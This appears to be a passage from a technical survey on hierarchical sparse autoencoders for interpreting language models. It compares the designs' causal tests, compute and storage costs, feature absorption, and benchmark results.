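A language-model judge is the most direct check on whether a person would find a link sensible, and it would easily reject political parties as a kind of time. But the judge is given only texts or descriptions, so it can't establish whether the model being studied uses the broader concept when it processes the narrower one. A probe is closer to that model's internal representation but still measures a correlation. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes this point with toy models. Even when every learned direction matches a true feature, only an intervention can establish that changing a direction has the effect its label implies.

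### Intervening on parent and child separately

One could test the pairs causally by adding each latent's vector to the language model's activations and observing how the predictions change. If Park and colleagues' theory holds for a real pair, adding the dog vector $d$ should not favour any particular breed, while adding the corgi part $c$ should favour corgis. If the time latent were a parent of the political-party latent, adding its vector should make party names more likely along with time words, which seems unlikely.

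Nobody appears to have published this test for the linked pairs of a gated or tree-structured SAE. *When Trees Are Not Enough* ran interventions, but on single latents for the first letters of words. The closest experiment is in *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which took word families from WordNet, such as fruit with its children apple, banana and pear. It added parent and child directions to layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and measured how far the score for the correct parent category rose above the scores for competing categories.

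| Direction added | Median change in the parent category's lead |
|---|---|
| Parent | +0.0523 |
| Child | +0.0523 |
| Parent with its sign reversed | −0.0474 |
| Random | −0.0003 |

The directions clearly matter, because random ones have almost no effect, but the parent's effect can't be distinguished from the child's. This would be expected if the child direction is roughly $d + c$, since adding it also adds the parent direction $d$. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the family as a whole has a causal effect, and that separating parent from child requires making the two directions perpendicular first. They used ordinary TopK SAEs without parent–child links. In a well-trained gated SAE, the child's vector should already be close to perpendicular to its parent's, which would make the experiment easier.

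*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) tested a hierarchy more directly, but its features are groups of neurons in a model's MLP layers, not SAE latents. The researchers intervened with each parent and child separately on 20 prompts. They then took all the tokens that any child promoted and measured what share the parent also promoted. This is a causal version of coverage and needs a similar safeguard, because a parent that promotes very many tokens will cover its children's tokens by chance. Scoring the same children against randomly chosen parents would give a baseline.

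*Many Are My Names* (2026) found in a preliminary check that removing a single SAE latent rarely changed a behaviour known to depend on it. Other latents may hold the same information, and the language model can recover it from other tokens. Adding a vector avoids this problem but pushes the activations outside their usual range, so researchers have to choose its strength carefully.

In gated designs, switching off a parent and letting the SAE recompute its output also switches off all the parent's descendants. The gate therefore guarantees that the parent's measured effect includes its children's effects, just as it guarantees coverage. To test the link, researchers have to subtract only the parent's vector and leave the children's contributions in place.

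## What does each design cost to train and run?

A structured dictionary can save computation even if its parent–child links are meaningless. H-SAE and the Switch SAE save it by scoring only a minority of their latents on each input, while Tree SAE and linked-level HSAE score all of theirs.

A design can reduce computation per input, stored parameters, memory traffic or training time while increasing another of the four. Computation per input is the number of multiplications needed to turn an activation vector into latents and back. Stored parameters are the weights that must fit in GPU memory. During training, Adam, the optimiser most of these groups use, keeps two more numbers for each weight. Memory traffic is the movement of weights and intermediate results to and from the processor, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Training time depends on the other three and on how efficient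 the code is. The counts below are calculated from the published formulas and settings, not measured.

### The flat baseline

With $d$ numbers in the activation vector and $M$ latents, a flat TopK encoder makes $Md$ multiplications, one per weight. The decoder needs only $kd$, because it can skip all but the $k$ latents that TopK keeps. For 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small, with $d = 768$ and $k = 32$, that is 18.9 million multiplications to encode and about 25,000 to decode. The dictionary stores $2Md$ weights, or 37.7 million.

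Skipping the zeros requires special code. Mudide and colleagues divide a training step into six computations and report that Gao and colleagues wrote software to speed up all of them except the encoder's forward pass. That pass then limits training speed, and storing every latent's score for a whole batch becomes the memory bottleneck. In this example, a batch of 8,192 vectors produces 201 million scores.

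Peter and Søgaard (2025) say in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* that encoding takes about six times as much computation as decoding when latents are very sparse. Counted in multiplications, the ratio here is 768. Six is about the ratio of a full training step that ignores sparsity to the encoder's forward pass. The training step takes $2Md$ multiplications forward and about $4Md$ backward, while the encoder's forward pass takes $Md$.

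### Nested prefixes: little arithmetic, noticeable time

A nested-prefix SAE also runs its encoder once. The example code from Bussmann and colleagues then decodes the latents in groups, adds each group's output to a running total, and measures the error after each group. It decodes each latent once, so five prefixes need no more decoder multiplications than one. The four extra error terms add about 9,000 multiplications at $d = 2{,}304$, compared with 151 million for the encoder of their 65,536-latent SAE.

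Bussmann and colleagues report that five nested dictionaries increased training time by about 50%. Peter and Søgaard used three and measured about 25% more time per step, an overhead that shrank quickly with greater sparsity and larger models. Neither paper breaks down the extra time. Memory traffic is a more likely cause than extra matrix work, because the GPU has to run several smaller matrix products instead of one large one and store a reconstruction for each prefix. Decoding each prefix from scratch, without using sparsity, would add 41% to the matrix work with five prefixes, but the example code avoids this.

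Even with its 50% overhead, the nested SAE would take about 17% less time to train than five separate SAEs with the same sizes as its prefixes, if training time is proportional to the number of latents. The five separate SAEs would have 118,784 latents in total, and the nested one has 55% as many.

The overhead also applies only during training. A trained nested-prefix SAE takes as much compute to run as a flat one. A user who needs only the broad latents can run the first 2,048 of 65,536, which takes 1/32 of the encoder compute. Peter and Søgaard showed that flat SAEs can also be shortened by sorting their latents by mean squared activation after training. This needs no extra training, but the shortened SAEs reconstructed worse than nested-prefix ones at every size tested.

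### H-SAE: cheap children, expensive maps

For H-SAE, let $m_{\text{top}}$ be the number of parents, $m_{\text{low}}$ the number of children per parent and $s$ the dimension of each child space. Keeping the main terms of the cost formula from Muchane and colleagues, one input needs about

$$m_{\text{top}}\,d \;+\; kd \;+\; 2ksd \;+\; k\,m_{\text{low}}\,s$$

multiplications. The first two terms are a flat TopK SAE made of the parents alone. The third covers the maps into and out of the child spaces, and the last covers scoring the children. On Gemma 2-2B, $d = 2{,}304$, and one of their configurations has about 16,384 parents with 16 children each, $k = 32$ and $s = 4$.

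| Step | Multiplications per input | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring and decoding the parents | 37.8 million | 75.5 million |
| Mapping into and out of the child spaces | 0.59 million | 302 million |
| Scoring and decoding the children | About 2,000 | 2.1 million |
| Total | 38.4 million | 380 million |

The children and their maps add 1.6% to the computation. A flat encoder with the same 278,528 latents would make 642 million multiplications, about 17 times as many as H-SAE. That ratio somewhat overstates H-SAE's advantage, because it counts a child limited to four dimensions as equal to a latent that can use all 2,304.

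Storage grows much more than computation. The full H-SAE has five times as many weights as its parents alone, although a flat SAE with 278,528 latents would need 1.28 billion. Nearly all of the increase comes from the maps. Once a parent has its maps, each additional child adds eight weights, compared with 4,608 for a flat latent. With 64 children per parent and eight-dimensional child spaces, the total rises to 696 million weights, but the children still account for only 1.2 million multiplications.

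These formulas also help check the claim that an H-SAE matched a flat SAE at a quarter of the compute. An H-SAE with 8,192 parents and 64 children per parent needs 20 million multiplications, and a flat SAE with 32,768 latents needs 76 million. The ratio is 27%, which suggests that the claim compares those two sizes.

Children add little compute only while $2ks$ is small compared with the number of parents and each parent has few children. Hill and colleagues' HiSAE drops the maps and scores 512 children for each of 32 active parents. In total it scores 16,384 children and 4,096 parents, so the children account for four fifths of the encoder's compute.

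Muchane and colleagues argue that the memory use of a training step also depends only on the active weights. That holds for a single input, but their batches contain 32,512 vectors with 32 active parents each. Each parent is therefore active 64 times per batch on average, so a typical batch probably uses most of the maps. If the code fetches the maps separately for every input, it moves about 19 billion numbers per batch. Grouping the inputs by parent would let it read each map once and move only 302 million.

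The forward-pass formula leaves out the orthogonality penalty, which compares every parent's encoder row with every parent's decoder vector. Computed directly, this takes $m_{\text{top}}^2 d$ multiplications per batch. Spread over the batch, that is 19 million per input, half as many as scoring the parents. With $E$ and $D$ as the parents' encoder and decoder matrices, an identity makes the penalty cheaper:

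$$\|ED\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(E^\top E\; D D^\top\big)$$

The right-hand side needs only two $d \times d$ matrices, which reduces the computation to 5.4 million operations per input. Subtracting the diagonal is then easy.

H-SAE trained slightly faster than a flat SAE, presumably one with as many latents as H-SAE has parents. The flat SAE needed an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, and Muchane and colleagues write that this loss happened to require exactly as much computation as the hierarchy. The counts agree if the loss uses 256 dead latents, since $256 \times 2{,}304 = 589{,}824$, the same as for the maps. The auxiliary loss was still slower because their simple implementation of it moved more data. They did not try to write the most efficient code or analyse the computation in detail, so the timing mainly shows that methods requiring the same amount of arithmetic can take different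 amounts of time.

Reading the training data can also become the bottleneck. The researchers' billion activation vectors take up 4.6 terabytes at two bytes per number. Keeping eight A100 GPUs busy required reading well over a gigabyte per second. At one gigabyte per second, four passes over the data would take about five hours, however little compute the encoder used.

### Switch SAEs: computation or memory

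A Switch SAE with $N$ experts and $M$ latents in total uses one expert's encoder and decoder per input, plus the router. Mudide and colleagues count its active parameters as

$$P = dN + \frac{2Md}{N}$$

and estimate six operations per active parameter for each training input. Running $e$ experts at once, as Scale SAE does, multiplies the second term by $e$. The table applies the formula to GPT-2 small.

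| Design | Active weights | Stored weights | Latents available to one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat TopK, 24,576 latents | 37.7 million | 37.7 million | 24,576 |
| Switch, 8 experts of 24,576 | 37.8 million | 302 million | 24,576 |
| Switch, 16 experts of 1,536 | 2.4 million | 37.8 million | 1,536 |
| Switch, 128 experts of 192 | 0.39 million | 37.8 million | 192 |

The last column shows why Switch SAEs reconstruct better than TopK at equal computation and worse at equal width. At equal computation, with eight large experts, each input has as many latents to choose from as in the flat SAE, and they come from a dictionary trained on similar inputs. The Switch SAE could roughly match the flat SAE if every expert copied its dictionary, and specialising can improve on that. At equal width, with 16 small experts, each input can use only a sixteenth of the latents, while a flat SAE could hold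 the same latents and choose from all of them. Which comparison matters depends on whether computation or memory is scarcer.

Mudide and colleagues also varied the dictionary size, using Switch SAEs with 8 and 64 experts. These often matched the error of TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the computation, but they needed more latents. Having more experts increased both the computation saved and the number of extra latents needed. At equal width, Switch SAEs did worse than TopK SAEs, but the gap narrowed as the dictionaries grew. This is encouraging for very large runs, although the trend may not continue beyond the sizes tested.

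The router holds at most 0.3% of the stored parameters in these experiments, and Mudide and colleagues treat it as negligible. That is reasonable for storage but less so for computation. With 128 experts, the router accounts for a quarter of the active weights, so the reduction in computation relative to the flat SAE is 96-fold, not the 128-fold they state. The formula reaches its minimum at $N = \sqrt{2M}$, or about 222 experts for this dictionary, where the reduction is $\sqrt{M/2}$, or 111-fold. Adding experts beyond that point increases computation.

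Routing also reduces the memory needed for latent scores. With 16 experts, a batch of 8,192 vectors produces 12.6 million scores instead of 201 million. The paper doesn't report training times, but it predicts the largest speed-ups on clusters where each GPU holds one expert. Distributing vectors evenly among the experts would then matter for speed as well as quality. In an even split, each expert receives 512 vectors from the batch. If one receives 2,000, the other GPUs have to wait for it.

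### Tree SAE: a gate after the work is done

As written, Tree SAE's gate formula requires computing every latent's ungated value before the gate can set any of them to zero. The encoder therefore performs the same $Md$ multiplications as a flat SAE's encoder, 18.9 million in the GPT-2 version. The gate can reduce the decoder's computation, but decoding already takes little.

The network could save more computation by scoring the first layer, then scoring only the children of its active parents. In the two-layer version with an L0 of 32, about 26 of 6,144 parents are active on each token. If every parent had three children, the second layer would need about 78 scores instead of 18,432, and the encoder's work would fall to a quarter. The actual reduction would be smaller, because reallocation gives frequently active parents more children and latents attached to the root always need scoring.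 The children's encoder rows would also be scattered through memory, whereas H-SAE gives each parent a fixed block of children that the code can fetch together.

Maintaining the tree takes little computation. The method in Cao and colleagues takes about 150,000 elementary steps to calculate the ideal number of children per parent for the largest layer, and it runs only once every 3,000 to 10,000 training steps. By comparison, encoding a single batch takes 97 billion multiplications. Tree SAE also uses the nested-prefix loss, with two or four reconstructions, so it should take at least as long to train as a nested-prefix SAE of the same size. The tree adds explicit parent-child links but does not reduce computation.

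### Linked-level HSAE: paying for every level

Linked-level HSAE trains 30,720 latents across its four levels to obtain a finest level of 16,384. On Gemma-2-2B, this takes 70.8 million encoder multiplications per input and 142 million stored weights, while the finest level alone would take 37.7 million multiplications and 75 million weights. A nested-prefix SAE with the same four sizes would need only the smaller amounts, because its levels share latents.

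Updating the links adds about 0.1% to the encoder's work, averaged over all inputs. Each update compares the encoder rows of all neighbouring levels, which takes 406 billion multiplications, but the algorithm does this only every 5,000 steps. Luo and colleagues describe the total overhead as modest compared with training the four SAEs separately. They attribute it mainly to the loss that ties parents to children and to the random swaps, which make the GPU fetch latents from scattered places in memory.

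A user who wants only the finest latents can discard the coarser levels after training, and running what remains takes the same compute as running an ordinary SAE. Using the tree requires running at least two levels.

### Three hours and six hours

Two of the papers give absolute training times. Cao and colleagues trained a Tree SAE with 24,576 latents in less than 3 GPU-hours on an A100. Luo and colleagues trained the four levels of a linked-level HSAE in about 6 hours on A800s, a variant of the A100 with slower connections between GPUs.

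The difference in training time is very weak evidence about the designs. At six operations per weight and input, Tree SAE's 500 million tokens require about $1.1 \times 10^{17}$ operations, and one pass over linked-level HSAE's 100 million activation vectors requires about $0.85 \times 10^{17}$. Linked-level HSAE's run took at least twice as long but involved slightly less arithmetic, unless it made more than one pass.

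The remaining gap could come from the code, the numerical precision or the scattered memory access. Luo and colleagues don't state how many GPUs they used, so their figure can't be converted to GPU-hours. The two groups also used different language models, and Cao's group streamed tokens during training while Luo's group collected the activations beforehand. Neither group reports the time for a flat SAE on the same system, which would have shown how much time the hierarchy adds.

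### Choosing which cost to hold fixed

The right nested-prefix baseline for H-SAE depends on which resource is limited. With the same computation as the H-SAE worked out above, a nested-prefix SAE could have about 16,600 latents. With the same number of stored weights, it could have about 82,000 latents but would need five times the H-SAE's computation. With the same number of latents as the H-SAE, it would need 17 times the computation and more than three times the storage.

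Running Gemma 2-2B takes roughly two billion multiplications per token. Adding the H-SAE increases this by about 2%, while adding a flat or nested-prefix SAE with 278,528 latents increases it by about a third. For someone applying an SAE to a large amount of text, an increase of a third is noticeable but not prohibitive.

The final table compares the designs at that dictionary size, with $d = 2{,}304$ and $k = 32$. The Switch SAE has 16 experts. The linked-level HSAE has four levels. The finest has 278,528 latents, and each coarser level has half as many as the next finer one. Here $n_\ell$ is the size of level $\ell$. The reported times come from the smaller or different runs described above.

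| Design | Main computation per input | Multiplications | Stored weights | Reported training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat TopK | $Md$ | 642 million | 1.28 billion | Baseline |
| Nested-prefix | $Md$ | 642 million | 1.28 billion | About 25% or 50% above flat |
| H-SAE | $m_{\text{top}}d + 2ksd$ | 38 million | 0.38 billion | Slightly below flat with an auxiliary loss |
| Switch SAE | $Md/N + dN$ | 40 million | 1.28 billion | None |
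| Tree SAE | $Md$ | 642 million | 1.28 billion | Under 3 A100 GPU-hours |
| Linked-level HSAE | $d\sum_\ell n_\ell$ | 1,204 million | 2.41 billion | About 6 hours on A800s |

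## Are the features more interpretable than those from nested-prefix training?

Tree SAE and a nested-prefix SAE of the same size need about the same computation and storage, so the choice between them depends on their latents. Tree SAE has explicit parent–child links between latents. Its gates might also make each latent easier to interpret, mainly by reducing absorption.

### Which absorption a gate prevents

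In the running example, a corgi input is $d + c$. Under absorption, the dog latent does not fire on this input, and a corgi latent with decoder $d + c$ reconstructs it alone. The corgi latent could be a child of the dog latent, in a later block, or beside it at the top level. The table gives the reconstruction loss on a corgi input for two-level designs, with the top level's own error weighted by 0.1, as in H-SAE.

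| What happens on a corgi | H-SAE | Nested-prefix SAE | Tree SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog latent outputs $d$ and a lower corgi latent adds $c$ | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| The dog latent is silent and the lower corgi latent has decoder $d + c$ | 2.2 | 2 | 4 |
| The dog latent is silent and a top-level corgi latent outputs $d + c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a nested-prefix SAE, absorption by a lower corgi latent raises the loss by one unit relative to the hierarchical code, because only the short prefix's reconstruction gets worse. In Tree SAE it raises the loss by three units, because turning off the dog latent also turns off its child, so none of the corgi is reconstructed.

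But the gate applies only to a parent's own children. If the corgi latent is instead a child of a "pets" latent, it can fire whenever the "pets" latent fires, and the loss in the middle row falls to 2 for Tree SAE and 0.2 for H-SAE.

No design penalises the top-level corgi latent in the last row. It is discouraged mainly because the first layer has few latents, and a "dog" latent helps reconstruct more text than a "corgi" latent. Nested prefixes protect broad latents in the same way, since the smallest prefixes also have few latents. The gate therefore gives broad latents more protection than the loss already does only where the tree happens to link the right two latents.

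### When a sparse code prefers the broad latent

Zhang and colleagues derive a threshold at which one broad latent gives a lower loss than several specific ones. Their model has a parent direction $v$ and children $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ and all the $r_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $\alpha$ sets how much each child differs from the parent. Children appear independently, and an input with $k$ children is their sum. The loss for a code is its squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent.

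Using one latent per child gives no error and costs $\lambda k$. Using only the parent, with value $k$, loses every child's own part and costs $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$. The parent alone is cheaper when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a text about a corgi and a greyhound has a threshold of 2, and a text about five breeds has a threshold of 1.25. In the parent-only outcome, the dog latent replaces the breed latents. Zhang and colleagues call this absorption, but it is the reverse of the failure that Chanin and colleagues described, in which the dog latent does not fire on some breeds.

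The threshold applies only when at least two siblings are active. With a corgi alone, the child latent gives a loss of $\lambda$ and the parent alone gives $\alpha^2 + \lambda$, so the child latent always has the lower loss. That child latent is $v + \alpha r$, which is the merged corgi latent $d + c$. The hierarchical code, with a dog latent and a separate latent for $c$, has a loss of $2\lambda$. For $k$ children its loss is $\lambda(k+1)$, which is always $\lambda$ more than the merged code's because it uses one more latent. Under this objective the hierarchical code never has the lowest loss, so an SAE needs something else to learn it, such as a prefix loss or a gate.

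The paper also shows that if the shortest nested prefix is a single latent that already points along $v$, using another latent for a child's own part lowers the loss when $\lambda < \alpha^2$. This limit is lower than the threshold above, so the nested-prefix SAE keeps the dog latent but loses the breed details at a lower $\lambda$. The theory does not cover gates, but the same trade-off applies to a gated child whose parent is already active. The assumption of one latent aligned with one parent is strong, because real first blocks hold hundreds or thousands of latents.

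The evidence for the threshold is mixed. On synthetic data, the threshold predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings, but that check compared the losses of the two codes without training an SAE, so it mostly confirms the algebra. With trained TopK SAEs, the switch came within one active latent of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

The preregistered test failed on public SAEs for Pythia-160m. Zhang and colleagues had required a correlation of −0.6 or lower and found +0.41. They then developed a different measure, which compares how well the decoder vectors match a word family's parent direction and its child directions. They fixed this measure before applying it to new families, where it gave −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. Randomly regrouped children did not reproduce these values, so the SAEs seem to reflect real families. However, the analysis uses family size in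 place of the number of active children and then controls for family size. Only $\alpha$ can then drive the correlation, so the dependence on $k$, the most distinctive part of the formula, remains untested.

Training also does not necessarily find the code with the fewest active latents. None of Plascencia's SAEs merged a pair, and they used 10 to 28 times as many active latents as the data contained features. The benefit of merging is that it reduces the number of active latents, which these SAEs were not doing.

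### Tree SAE and nested prefixes on GPT-2 small

Cao and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained Tree SAEs, nested-prefix SAEs with the same blocks, TopK SAEs and Matching Pursuit SAEs on the same 500 million tokens. All had 24,576 latents, and L0 ranged from 32 to 80. Tree SAEs and nested-prefix SAEs share a loss, an activation rule and nearly the same number of active latents in each block, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the gates and the reallocation of children.

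Two of the measures, splitting and absorption, use the first letters of words. Splitting occurs when adding a second latent improves the F1 score for detecting a letter by more than 0.03. Absorption occurs when the main latents for a letter miss a word that a linear probe gets right. The composition score averages each latent's highest cosine similarity to any other latent, and lower is better. For automated interpretability, a language model uses examples of a latent's activations to predict how other examples will rank.

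| Measure | Tree SAE against nested-prefix | TopK | Matching Pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | About equal | Worse than both | Worst |
| Absorption | About equal | Worse than both | Worst |
| Composition | Slightly worse | Clearly worse than both | Worst |
| Automated interpretability | About equal | Similar, slightly lower at an L0 of 80 | Lower, and falling as L0 rises |
| Reconstruction | Better | Worse than Tree SAE | Best |

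Cao and colleagues give the scores only in charts and mention no repeated runs. *SynthSAEBench* warns that results on the language-model benchmarks behind several of these measures vary substantially between runs, so small differences in either direction may be noise.

The tie on absorption suggests that most of the improvement over TopK comes from the multi-level loss, which both designs use. The gate would add protection only if the latent for "short" were a child of the latent for words starting with S. Reallocation does not depend on meaning, so such a match would arise largely by chance.

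The interpretability score mostly measures narrow latents. Cao and colleagues sampled 200 latents at random from each SAE, and only about 12 would come from the first layer of a four-layer tree. A tie on this sample is good evidence that gates do not make the narrow latents less interpretable, but it provides very little evidence about the broad ones, which a hierarchy is supposed to improve.

The composition score is more relevant to the corgi problem, because merging makes the corgi latent's vector more similar to the dog latent's, which raises the score. Tree SAE's slightly worse score may therefore mean that it merges a little more, or that it learns more near-duplicates. If the average includes dead latents, Tree SAE's larger number of them could also hide part of the difference, because a vector that has stayed close to a random direction in 768 dimensions would score only about 0.15.

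Tree SAE's clearest advantage is in reconstruction. It reconstructs better than a flat TopK SAE, which is surprising because Tree SAE has gates and a multi-level loss, while the flat SAE trains for reconstruction alone. One possible reason is that the gate keeps a corgi latent off when the text isn't about dogs, so the latent only has to distinguish corgis from other dogs, whereas a flat latent has to reject all other text with a single dot product.

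A difference in training may also contribute to Tree SAE's lead. Restricting the auxiliary loss to the first layer improved Tree SAE's reconstruction, but the TopK and nested-prefix baselines applied that loss to the whole dictionary. A similar change might have improved the baselines too, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

### Smaller and larger dictionaries

Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison with 6,144 and 49,152 latents. At the smaller size, Tree SAE beat nested-prefix training on splitting, absorption, composition and automated interpretability. At the larger size, the two performed about equally, except that the four-layer Tree SAE scored slightly lower on interpretability. Tree SAE's advantage therefore shrank as the dictionary grew, although Cao and colleagues conclude that it scales better. That trend is unfavorable for anyone planning a dictionary with millions of latents.

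The experiment also changed sparsity along with dictionary size. The L0 was 8 for the small dictionary and 64 for the large one, so the small SAEs had to reconstruct each input with far fewer active latents. Tree SAE's advantage may therefore depend on high sparsity rather than on a small dictionary. The nested-prefix baseline also had a single auxiliary loss instead of one for each prefix, which may have left it with more dead latents at an L0 of 8.

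Matching the layers was also harder with so few active latents. In the small four-block nested-prefix SAE, the second block had 0.41 active latents on average and the fourth had 1.45. Tree SAE's limits had to be whole numbers, so its second and fourth layers each got a limit of 1. As a result, the tree's second layer was more than twice as active as the block it was supposed to match.

### Matching pursuit

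*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduced Matching Pursuit SAEs, which have no separate encoder. At each step, the algorithm takes the dot product of every decoder vector with the unexplained part of the input, picks the latent with the largest product, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats the process on what remains. Costa and colleagues intended this to suit hierarchies. Once the dog latent has explained $d$, only $c$ remains, and the next step can pick a latent for the breed.

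That works if the dictionary contains $d$ and $c$. Suppose it instead contains $d$ and a merged corgi vector of length 1, $(d + c)/\sqrt{2}$. On a corgi, the dog latent scores 1 and the merged latent 1.41, so the algorithm picks the merged latent, which leaves no residual. On a plain dog, the scores are 1 and 0.71, so it picks the dog latent. Each input takes one step, and absorption is perfect because the dog latent never fires on corgis. Matching pursuit gets this result from its selection rule, while a linear encoder has to learn the adjusted row $d - c$.

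Costa and colleagues' own test favoured their matching pursuit SAE. Their synthetic data had 20 concepts. Eleven were parents, and three of those had three children each. ReLU SAEs and BatchTopK SAEs (which limit active latents per batch instead of per input) absorbed the parents. The nested-prefix SAE kept the hierarchy but gave siblings negative similarities that the true concepts did not have. Only the matching pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the relations within them, as long as siblings were not too similar.

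The result was the opposite on language models. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) reports a test on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of about 32,000 latents and L0 values of about 85 and 265. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but the most absorption. It was also the worst at predicting labels from one or 16 latents, across more than 140 classification datasets. Nested-prefix SAEs had the worst reconstruction and the least absorption. Chanin describes this as "not a rigorous analysis", but the results agree with Cao and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2.

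*SynthSAEBench* offers an explanation. Packing the same features into fewer dimensions, which increases the overlap between them, made the other SAEs reconstruct less well. Matching pursuit reconstructed better, but its latents matched the true features less closely. With more overlap, its flexible selection could find combinations of latents that happened to fit the input. Better reconstruction can therefore accompany worse latents, which matters for Tree SAE too because its lead over nested prefixes is in reconstruction.

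### Data with known trees

Synthetic data remove the need to guess which features a language model has. The standard *SynthSAEBench* data contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees in which every parent has four children that never appear together. *SynthSAEBench* trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, using five random seeds for each setting.

On the benchmark's synthetic data, nested-prefix SAEs matched the true features best, although they reconstructed poorly. Their latents detected features with an F1 score of up to 0.88, compared with 0.97 for supervised probes. Nested-prefix SAEs stayed ahead across different tree depths and strengths of correlation between features. The published comparison doesn't include a gated design, even though the data should suit one well, because the generator switches a child feature off whenever its parent is off,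 as Tree SAE's gate does.

In the much smaller toy experiment from *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Tree SAE recovered fewer features than the nested-prefix SAE. Poor training may explain that result, so it is weak evidence against gates. Still, none of the available synthetic evidence supports preferring them.

### First letters and meanings

Most absorption scores in this literature come from the first-letter test. Researchers use it because the right answer is known for every word, while deciding whether a token concerns dogs takes judgement. But spelling and meaning produce different trees. "Short" belongs under words that start with S in a tree based on spelling, but with "tall" and "long" under a latent for size in one based on meaning.

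A Tree SAE can give the latent for "short" only one parent. If the tree is organized by meaning, its gate does nothing to keep the latent for words starting with S firing on "short", so even a perfect hierarchy of meanings could score badly on the first-letter test. A prefix loss doesn't depend on particular parent-child pairs, so it rewards an early S latent for firing on "short" regardless of where the later "short" latent belongs in the hierarchy. The test may therefore understate what gates do for semantic features, but the gates could equally be failing on those features in ways the test doesn't detect.

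In an example of semantic absorption from Muchane and colleagues, a flat SAE's latent for ratings and rankings seemed to lose some of its inputs to a separate latent for university rankings. Their H-SAE had a ratings parent with children for specific agencies such as Nielsen, for demographics and for media such as television episodes. H-SAE also learned families based on sound. It represented a word about the creator of the Smurfs with a parent for words that sound like "pay" and a child for the token "Pey". These examples were hand-picked, so they do not show how often either kind of family avoids absorption.

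### Scores that cannot be chained together

The papers that introduced H-SAE, the Switch SAE and linked-level HSAE include no nested-prefix baseline. H-SAE's improvement over TopK also can't be compared with nested-prefix training's improvement over TopK, because the experiments differ too much.

| Design | Main model and layer | Baselines | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree SAE | GPT-2 small, layer 5 | Nested-prefix, TopK, Matching Pursuit | 32 to 80 |
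| H-SAE | Gemma 2-2B, layer 20 | TopK | 32 parents and up to 32 children |
| Switch SAE | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | TopK, Gated, ReLU | 8 to 128 |
| Linked-level HSAE | Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | Four separately trained SAEs | About 50 at each level |

An indirect comparison assumes that flat SAE baselines are comparable across papers, but they can differ widely. In the two tests of linked-level HSAE, on the same layer of the same model, the flat baseline's absorption rate was 16% in one and 51% in the other, so the same design appears to reduce absorption by a factor of two or five, depending on the test. Differences in dictionary size, sparsity and the definition of absorption can all change the baseline.

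H-SAE also has extra active latents, which could account for part of its improvement over TopK. Extra latents can't explain Tree SAE's improvement, because Cao and colleagues held the total number of active latents fixed.

These papers do not provide comparable automated interpretability scores. Muchane and colleagues chose not to run an automated test on H-SAE because they consider general-purpose versions misleading, particularly for abstract features. Mudide and colleagues asked a language model which passages would activate a latent, while Cao and colleagues asked for a ranking of examples by activation, and scores from these two tests cannot be converted into each other.
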